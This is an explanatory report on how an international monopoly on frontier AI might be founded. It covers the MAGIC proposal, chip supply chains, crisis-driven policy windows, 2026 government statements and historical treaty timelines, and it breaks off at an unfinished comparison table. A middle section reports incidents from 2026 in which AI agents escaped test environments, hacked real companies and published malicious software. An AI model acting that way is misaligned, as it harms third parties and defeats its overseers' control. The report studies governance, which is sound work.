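# How an international monopoly on advanced AI could come into being

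## What is an international AI monopoly, and what would it take to found one?

An international AI monopoly is an arrangement in which a single body, overseen by several governments, is the only developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. No such body exists. Some advocates of a monopoly fear that companies and countries racing one another will build systems nobody can control. Others worry more that a single government will gain sole control of frontier AI, and see joint ownership as the way to prevent it.

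The proposal that states the idea most plainly dates from 2023. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described a consortium that would be the only institution in the world with permission to build advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence: AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. (The three authors borrow a looser definition from OpenAI, under which a system need only outperform people at most such work.)

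MAGIC has four characteristics. It is exclusive, so nobody else may train models above a set size. It is safety-focused, so its researchers would first try to match existing models using designs they could prove safe, and would scale up only if that worked. It is secure, with isolated hardware, background checks and barriers between research teams. And it is collective, which means that a treaty creates it, any country may join, and the members share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

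To keep the monopoly exclusive, signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues put at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps in training a model). Export controls against countries that stayed out or cheated, and a register of advanced chips, would help enforce the ban. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same threshold, above which a moratorium would bind everyone except MAGIC. In a band below the threshold, MAGIC or a regulator it certifies would supervise training, and below that band nothing would change.

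The 2023 threshold is now out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4, already public when the MAGIC paper came out, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, and anyone can get a copy of it by downloading its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A ban at the 2023 threshold would now forbid people to repeat training runs whose results they can already download. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the threshold to move down, because better algorithms get more out of each operation.

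The MAGIC proposal also explicitly leaves aside political feasibility and the laws that a ban would need. In its short sketch of how MAGIC might begin, the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development each impose a national moratorium, the moratoria become the basis of a treaty, and the treaty creates MAGIC. The proposal does not explain why a government would stop its own leading companies first and trust its rivals to follow. The precedents it cites are not much help here either. The Montreal Protocol phased out a class of chemicals, and the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime project of the US military. In neither case did rival governments hand a profitable technology already in use to a body they shared.

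### Neighbouring arrangements

MAGIC would be a monopoly by law, since treaty and statute would make every other frontier project illegal. A monopoly can also exist in practice, when rivals are legally free to compete but cannot get the chips, money or people they need. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines a project under direct US government control, points out that such a project could use so much of the computing supply that it would effectively ban frontier training elsewhere, without literally nationalising any company. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts either kind. It considers even a short monopoly valuable, because a developer with no close rivals can pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without being overtaken.

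A monopoly that exists in practice but not in law needs no treaty and could arise without anyone intending it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would grow into a de facto world government if AI began improving itself fast enough. A monopoly of this kind lasts only until a competitor gets enough chips, while a legal monopoly lasts as long as its members keep enforcing it.

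People confuse several other institutions with a monopoly, most often an inspection agency. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the options for international bodies into four models: an expert panel like the one on climate change, a standards body that might also monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to frontier systems, and a joint safety research project. None of them requires everyone else to stop building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also treats an inspection agency, a chip-control treaty and a joint project among allies as separate institutions that could reinforce each other. A monopoly would still need inspectors to check that outsiders have stopped building.

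An international AI monopoly is a ban on advanced AI development with an exception for one project. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a ban in which the NATO states and China agree to a ceiling on the computing power used in any one training run. It is hard to decide when to raise the ceiling, and past treaties offer little guidance, since none of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. A monopoly would let research continue, but every signatory will want to know who controls the one project still running.

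Miotti calls MAGIC, the shared laboratory, a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. The comparison fits the pooling of scientists and money, but not MAGIC's exclusivity. CERN has the world's largest collider because the machine is enormously expensive, and its members never outlawed colliders elsewhere.

### What a founding has to accomplish

Whatever the route, a monopoly becomes real only when six things have happened.

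1. Governments agree. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing the project with an initial coalition, and making an early, believable promise that all other countries can take part. A smaller group could start, but each country that stays out and can still train a frontier model is a hole in the ban.

2. The members gain control of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. They need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Belfield describes one way to check: auditors send cryptographic challenges to chips at random, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody declared.

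3. The existing developers come in, with their staff and their model weights. MAGIC's researchers would begin by experimenting on the largest current models, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how they would obtain them from the companies that own them. Forethought would hire one or more of the companies as contractors. Either way the weights need guarding, because a thief with a copy ends the monopoly. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company reached even the third of the five security levels that the research institute RAND had defined, and that level is meant for criminal gangs and disloyal employees, well short of hostile states.

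4. Members outlaw frontier projects outside the shared one, and settle what they will do about countries that never signed.

5. Somebody pays. Belfield, projecting the trends of 2024 forward, reckoned that a frontier training run in 2030 could need the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100s (an advanced AI chip already on sale in 2023), 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Forethought's figure for the largest run at the end of the decade is $1 trillion.

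6. A governing board takes charge, with rules for reaching decisions. It would have to settle what values to train into the system, who may use it, and whether the weights ever leave the building. Hausenloy and colleagues say a good deal about how members would share the benefits and offer no voting rule at all.

### Why the chip supply chain makes exclusion conceivable

The second of these acts looks possible because so few companies can make the chips. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* attributes about 90 per cent of advanced chips to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Only ASML of the Netherlands supplies the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the critical path runs through only five countries. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* adds that the United States and its friends control many lesser-known inputs. Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps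 have between one and three manufacturers, with the nuclear trade, where each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide. In theory, a coalition of half a dozen governments could therefore decide who gets the means to train a frontier model.

No single government could do it alone, though. Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, observes that the companies holding the key technologies in Europe, Asia and the United States depend on one another. That gives each of their governments something to bargain with. Clingendael also notes China's significant progress in making its own chips, and a coalition could not block production in a supply chain it does not own.

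Chips already in circulation are also a problem. When Hausenloy and colleagues wrote, most commercial customers could buy AI chips freely and nobody tracked where the chips went. They cite an estimate that perhaps 30 organisations, and fewer than 100, could assemble enough to train a leading model. An outsider with enough chips could move quickly, since, according to Finke, the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months.

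Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million four years later. A great many organisations could afford that, including ones that no treaty would have monitored. Control of chips can probably keep outsiders from building the newest systems for some years, but they would soon be able to build older ones. For a monopoly to last, outsiders would also need some reason to stay out.

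### Who holds the frontier in December 2026

Private American companies lead in advanced AI, but none has a secure lead. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. By 3 December a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the different index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to a Fudan University commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The founders of an AI monopoly would therefore have to buy, hire or compel private firms, rather than simply merge state laboratories.

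How far behind everyone else is depends a good deal on how the gap is measured. Raschka takes the score of an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. By this method, on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gap is larger if the companies with closed models had equally good ones in private before those dates, as they may have.

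The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, placing it about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI included tests that were not public, so other comparisons may show a smaller gap partly because of the tests they use. CAISI's estimate is close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

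Stanford's index, by contrast, found that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The two kinds of figure are compatible, because when models improve this quickly, a small difference in score can still take months to make up. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls.

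For anyone founding a monopoly, the fact that the weights are open may matter more than exactly how many months open models lag, because governments can stop the next training run but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, anyone could download a system as good as the best public one of 64 days earlier. In hacking, one of the abilities that worries governments most, the gap is longer but still short. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is about half a year behind.

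The two leading countries would also bring different industries into a merger. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Washington could therefore negotiate with a few owners at once, while Beijing would have to deal with many more and keep updating its list of which companies to include.

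### Four ways to begin

Founders could carry out the six acts in more than one order, and which act comes first accounts for much of the difference between the possible routes.

A crisis could lead governments to adopt the ban first. In this route, a warning shot, meaning a harmful or nearly harmful AI event short of irreversible catastrophe, convinces them of a danger they had discounted, and they accept limits and a common body that they would have refused shortly before. In another route, a few friendly democracies would agree to pool their chips and money, and admit rivals later. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" and Belfield's allied public-private partnership are designs of this type.

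In a national project, one government starts directing its country's frontier developers, builds a lead, and only then opens the project to other states. The last route is a bargain offered by a country that already has a monopoly in practice, or close to it. That country has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals if it chose to. It offers its rivals a share of control if they give up their own projects.

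Each route faces the same three tests: time, legitimacy and durability. The founders must finish before rivals catch up or the systems become too dangerous to allow further delay. The monopoly needs both a good claim to rule and acceptance by the people it affects, and it can have either without the other. It must also keep both its members and its powers, because an organisation can retain every member for decades while national governments gradually take back its actual powers.

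## Could an AI disaster or near miss set one off?

Political scientists have studied how disasters sometimes produce new institutions. The best-known account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people argue about what deserves attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft solutions, often years before anybody in power wants one. The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three come together, and somebody who has promoted a solution for years can attach it to a problem that politicians suddenly want to solve.

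Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) looked at the focusing events that open these windows. Birkland defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depended largely on whether an organised group was ready to use it. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, supporters and opponents of nuclear power largely continued their existing argument.

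On this account, a shock leads to a new institution only under four conditions. People have to notice the event and keep paying attention long enough to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. They have to agree, at least roughly, on what caused it. Somebody must already have drafted a proposal that addresses that cause, because a crisis leaves little time to invent one. And the leaders who could adopt the proposal have to expect to gain from it, in votes, security or standing. The opportunity to act also passes quickly. Kingdon noticed that it sometimes ends because people have passed some minor measure and feel that they have dealt with the problem.

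Kingdon was describing policy windows in a single government. A monopoly on frontier AI would need them to open at about the same time in every country that can train a frontier model, but an event that frightens American officials may look to Chinese officials like an American embarrassment.

### What the event would have to show

A shock that got through all four steps could still lead to something other than a monopoly, because people choose a remedy to fit the cause they blame. If they decide one company was careless, they will want stricter domestic rules. If they decide nobody can control systems this powerful, a ban makes more sense. If a rival state's AI did the damage, the likely response is a bigger national programme. A shared monopoly becomes a natural answer when people blame competition itself, for instance because two developers each released a system they knew was unsafe for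 fear of coming second.

Even then, a ban would be an equally suitable response. Governments would prefer a shared project only if they had a reason to keep building AI. They might want stronger AI to defend themselves against dangerous systems whose weights had already spread, or they might not want to give up the medicines and economic growth they expect from it. The leading country would also need a reason to share control when it could run the project alone.

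Suppose that an American and a Chinese system both escaped their developers' control in the same month and shut down hospitals in other countries, and that investigators found each company had cut its testing short to beat the other. That would be about as clear an argument for a common body as any event could provide. An accident is unlikely to have all these features, though, and most of the accidents one can easily imagine involve a single developer.

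### The case for having a design ready

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's design for an international project, only tentatively supports one. He is more confident that somebody should work out the details beforehand, in case an event suddenly and greatly changes political sentiment and leaders move quickly. His note therefore includes a draft treaty in plain English, although he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In Kingdon's terms, he is adding to the policy stream. If a crisis came and the only detailed plans were for a ban or a national project, governments would probably pick one of those.

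MacAskill's argument also depends on what American leaders believe about AI. They may see it as about as important as electricity or the internet. Or they may take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that, for example, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Leaders who expected an explosion would give up far more to manage it. America's allies, fearing that they were about to lose all influence, might make threats that now look far-fetched, such as refusing to supply chip-making machines. He thinks an international project would be more likely if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't.

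A warning shot could change their minds, but it would have to persuade them that AI is about to accelerate its own development, which is the belief MacAskill's argument depends on. An AI system that breaks into a company's servers shows that it is capable and hard to control, but gives much less evidence that this acceleration is near. A sudden jump in a laboratory's results might build more support for his project than an accident would, even if the jump hurt nobody.

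### The incidents of 2026

The summer of 2026 partly tested these ideas, through near misses rather than a disaster. According to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

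OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted its competitor Anthropic to review its own tests, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. One model had reached a production database, and another had published malicious software that ended up on 15 real systems.

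On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a further case in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. CNN reported the same month that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic then found a fourth case of its own. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four and reports that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

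These events fit Birkland's definition only loosely. Anyone can see an oil spill, but Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and the company did not find it until August. The public learned of it because the company searched its own records and published what it found. Before AI accidents can change policy, governments need some way of hearing about them. In her letter, Onwurah asked the minister whether Britain's reporting requirements were adequate.

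### Why a warning may come to nothing

Experts may disagree about the cause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The security specialists quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) drew a lesson about the controls that organisations put around AI. A configuration error cannot be the full explanation, because in the AI Security Institute's case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

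All of these explanations may be true, but each suggests a fix that a company can make by itself, without a treaty, such as better isolation or better training. Anyone using these incidents to argue for a monopoly would have to show that the companies had been careless because they were racing, and a misconfigured test is weak evidence of that.

People may also get used to such events. By 24 September Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), was saying that a new incident came to light almost daily. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, meant this as a reason for urgency, but daily incidents soon attract less attention. However, Kingdon observed that people often dismiss a first crisis as a fluke and take the problem seriously only after a second. The hack of Hugging Face was harder to see as OpenAI's problem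 alone once Anthropic, Meta and Google had reported cases too. The cluster of incidents in 2026 seems to have helped hold attention for at least two months, judging by the main international statements, which came in late September.

A would-be monopoly also faces the danger that people will blame particular firms or one country. All four companies are American, so a European official could reasonably see the problem as American companies needing stricter supervision. The European Commission's response fits this pattern. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The link to the incidents is direct, since both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

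The investigations would not create a new body. Since 2 August the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and to fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may be unable to use these powers here, because some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this sort of testing, as The Next Web reported in October. Kingdon would probably have recognised the sequence, in which an event drew attention and officials reached for a tool they already had. The result would fall far short of a monopoly, since both companies would go on developing frontier AI under closer supervision.

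Finally, a warning can lead governments to compete for national control of AI. A model that accidentally breaks into companies also shows what a government could do with one deliberately. Some governments may respond by demanding tighter control of their own developers, or even nationalising them, and others by trying to build their own frontier model.

There is evidence of such a scramble in Europe, but the incidents did not start it. On 12 June Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, confirmed to the Dutch parliament that Dutch and other European users had lost access without any say. Four days after the switch-off, Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the Dutch government to lead in strengthening the conditions for frontier development in Europe,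 so that access to AI would not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. By 2 September the Government of the Netherlands (2026) had said jointly with France that it wanted to "double down" on European action to develop frontier models.

The motion was driven by fear of American control over AI, not fear of AI escaping control altogether. That fear could lead Europeans to demand a share in a joint project, but it could just as easily lead them to join the race as another competitor.

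### What governments proposed

Domestic rules and bans, neither involving a shared project, were under discussion before the international statements came out. Onwurah cited the Hugging Face hack in a letter of 4 September and asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from AI companies were enough. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence, amid growing fears of systems escaping human control.

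The most ambitious international response was a joint statement led by Norway and Finland. A few days before it appeared, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told a news agency that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) linked the remark to a public warning about the pace of AI from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. So both the incidents and alarm from inside the companies probably helped produce the statement.

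The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) names no company but clearly refers to the incidents. The signatories say they have recently seen AI systems get around testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real systems. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

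Such an institution would be an inspectorate with the power to convene meetings. It would not combine any developers, and every company and country would remain free to build frontier AI. But a monopoly would also need inspectors, and an agreed threshold would at least give governments a set point at which to consider stronger measures. The signatories asked only that UN members explore the idea.

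By 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. The Dutch signature matters because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch. The list also shows that a policy window can open unevenly. None of the signatories is home to a leading frontier developer, so they had little to give up by calling for control, while the United States and China, which had the most to give up, did not sign.

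The UN General Assembly opened the same week, and Aguirre's statement describes it from a campaigner's point of view. A UN-backed scientific panel cited the Hugging Face hack in warning that safeguards were "unravelling". The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Agents belonging to one of the other two companies had carried out the July hack on Hugging Face. The three heads asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of these measures would stop their companies from competing. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and a monopoly that included the American companies could hardly begin without American consent.

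France launched its own initiative on 9 November. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its preamble refers to earlier meetings and to the September call, but cites no particular incident. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results. They also declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which fits poorly with giving one organisation sole charge of frontier development.

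The most recent proposal comes from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In September he was planning to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named the agreement the "Manchester Compact" and described four guardrails for it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The guardrails are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

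The compact would not set up a new international body or limit who may build frontier AI, so it is further from a monopoly than the September call, which at least raised the possibility of an institution. Its advantage is its forum, the G20, whose members include the United States and China. An agreement there could therefore include the two countries that any monopoly would most need.

Burnham's announcement gives two reasons for acting and does not mention the summer's test incidents. The first reason is a forecast that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute had written to Burnham about the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more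 powerful systems. The second reason is a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably made possible.

Burnham's response to the attack was domestic. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, and promised to pass a tougher cybersecurity law. But he used the forecast to argue for an international agreement. This is only one case, but it fits MacAskill's argument fairly well, because the prospect of AI accelerating its own development did more to push a leader towards cooperating with other governments than an actual attack did.

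### Whether to wait for a bigger shock

On 23 September, the day of the Security Council briefing, Miotti (2026), who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti evidently thought the world had already had at least one.

Waiting for an accident to prompt a monopoly is dangerous because nobody can ensure that the accident will stop short of irreversible catastrophe. If only a very large shock would bring the United States and China into one project, that shock may be too large to recover from. Waiting also makes it harder to exclude others from advanced AI, because the models that anyone can download keep getting better.

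Governments that have not been frightened enough may refuse. After a summer of incidents in 2026, 21 countries were willing to explore an institution, but the American president was not. This is discouraging for people who expect near misses to persuade governments, and at least as discouraging for people who hope to persuade them without near misses. The incidents did limited damage, so how governments would respond to a real disaster remains unknown. It is also early to judge, because some past institutions took years to emerge from the crises that prompted them.

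Preparing a design, as MacAskill recommends, takes few resources and does not require anyone to wait. The prohibition Miotti wants could even become the first half of a monopoly, as in the MAGIC plan. But a ban would not produce the shared laboratory by itself. Somebody in government would have to want such a laboratory, and none of the official proposals that followed the 2026 incidents included one.

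## How fast have international bodies been built after crises?

Governments have sometimes agreed on a new international arrangement within five months of a crisis, and sometimes taken more than five years. Six cases show the range: the United Nations, the International Energy Agency, two conventions on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl, the Financial Stability Board, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. None of the six took an industry or a weapon away from its members, as a monopoly on frontier AI would have to, so they are better evidence of how quickly governments can write a treaty than of how quickly they could give up something valuable.

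### The United Nations

The conference that produced the UN Charter lasted two months. According to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, delegates from 50 countries began work on 25 April 1945, before Germany had surrendered, and adopted the Charter unanimously on 25 June.

Those two months came at the end of a much longer process. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, trace it to 1939, when Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began planning a postwar organisation. Serious work began in 1942, when a subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943, American officials had a draft with all the main parts of the UN: a small council in which the great powers had vetoes, an assembly of all the members, a secretariat and a court.

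Other governments joined in gradually. The United Nations' *Preparatory Years* dates the first official commitment to a world organisation to October 1943, when the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China made it jointly in Moscow. The four powers worked out a detailed proposal at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944. In February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled at Yalta how the Security Council would vote, and invitations to the San Francisco conference went out in March. The conference was quick partly because the great powers had left it little to decide.

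Countries then had to ratify the Charter, usually with their parliaments' approval. It could take effect only once the five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. This took four months, largely because the American government had prepared for it. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, so Roosevelt and Truman gave senior Republicans major roles in the negotiations. The State Department also sent the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

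The UN Charter came into force on 24 October 1945, almost exactly two years after the Moscow commitment, and the General Assembly first met the following January, as HISTORY.com's *United Nations Charter signed* (2010) notes. Delegates had signed the Charter on 26 June, less than three weeks before the first nuclear test, so it has no provision for nuclear weapons, and governments had to start a separate negotiation about them within months.

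### The International Energy Agency

When Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States, the Netherlands and several other countries in October 1973, European governments already had an arrangement for sharing oil in a shortage. It belonged to the OECD, an organisation of industrial democracies, and needed a unanimous vote. They never used it. According to the International Energy Agency's history of its founding, nobody officially proposed using it because unanimity was out of reach. By January 1974 the producers had raised the price of a barrel from $2.59 to $11.65.

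Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposed a new body in a speech in London on 12 December 1973, about eight weeks after the embargo began. Thirteen countries met in Washington in February, and all except France agreed to form a group to work out a programme. The group soon grew to 17 countries and negotiated in Brussels from March to November. Sixteen of them signed the treaty on 18 November 1974, 11 months after Kissinger's speech.

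The treaty required members to keep enough oil to last 60 days without imports (later 90), and to cut consumption and share their oil in a severe shortage. Because the unanimity rule had just failed them, the founders let the agency's secretariat start the sharing system by finding that a shortage had reached a set level. They also adopted weighted voting, in which some members' votes count more than others, and let a majority make most decisions.

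The founders saved time by placing the agency inside the OECD, which gave it offices, staff and legal status from the first day. Any OECD member could have vetoed this, but members could also abstain without blocking the others. France, Finland and Greece abstained, and all three later joined.

The agency's founders also used provisional application, under which countries follow a treaty once they sign it, before they ratify it. The founders expected ratification to take at least six months, and it took 14. The agency's board first met on the day of the signing, and the agency had been working for more than a year when the treaty formally came into force on 19 January 1976.

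But provisional application was seriously limited, because signatories had to follow the treaty only as far as their existing laws allowed. Until a country ratified, it had a valid excuse not to meet any obligation that conflicted with its laws. Some countries were slow to ratify, and the board had to repeatedly extend the treaty's ratification deadline of 1 May 1975.

The agency's members also did not use its emergency powers soon after it was founded. Its first coordinated release of oil came 16 years later, on 17 January 1991, at the start of the Gulf War, when it activated a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available, according to an IEA factsheet.

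### The Chernobyl conventions

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Nine days later the leaders of the G7, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention that would oblige countries to report nuclear accidents. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene a group of experts. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. They drafted two conventions, one on reporting accidents and the other on helping countries that suffer them. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident.

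The reporting convention, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), took effect a month later. It needed the consent of only three states, and three gave it on the first day. The Dutch government's treaty database shows that the Netherlands applied it provisionally from the day it came into force. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

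The experts could finish in under four weeks partly because they could work from existing guidelines. The IAEA had issued non-binding guidelines on both subjects after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and its record of the 1986 negotiations prints them alongside the working drafts. Governments turned the guidelines into obligations only after the much worse accident at Chernobyl, as Kingdon would have expected.

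The obligations were also light. A country must report an accident that could spread radiation across a border, but the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lets each country decide whether and on what terms it can help another. Neither convention covers how governments run their reactors, and a treaty on that subject took much longer. Jankowitsch and Flakus report in *International convention on nuclear safety* that 84 countries adopted the first treaty to deal directly with the safety of nuclear power plants on 17 June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl.

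### A body without a treaty and two slow negotiations

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, was set up without a treaty and so avoided the delays that a treaty brings. In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the leaders of the G20 called for the Financial Stability Forum, a group that the G7 countries had set up in 1999, to admit more members. At their London summit on 2 April 2009, they gave it more members, a broader mandate and a new name, and the board met for the first time in June. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, so no parliament had to ratify it. The board can review members' rules and recommend changes, but it cannot make anyone adopt them.

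The IAEA itself took much longer to found. President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN on 8 December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. He wanted the nuclear powers to contribute uranium and other fissile material to a common bank. Negotiators needed almost three years to agree on a statute, which 81 countries approved in October 1956 and which came into force in July 1957. The bank stayed small because the nuclear powers kept nearly all their material. The agency instead worked mainly on promoting and inspecting civilian nuclear energy, and it did not adopt its first inspection rules until 1961.

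The Pandemic Agreement has been slower still. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020, in the first year of Covid-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) says its member states adopted an agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. UTMB's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that negotiations took more than three years and that the text emphasizes national sovereignty.

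Countries still cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement. It opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies make with them, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The annex was due in May 2026, but every member state supported more time, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush. Delegations were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. On 13 November, the WHO announced a new target of the May 2027 assembly in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS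 Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries will have to ratify the agreement.

### The six cases compared

| | United Nations | International Energy Agency | Chernobyl conventions | Financial Stability Board | International Atomic Energy Agency | Pandemic Agreement |
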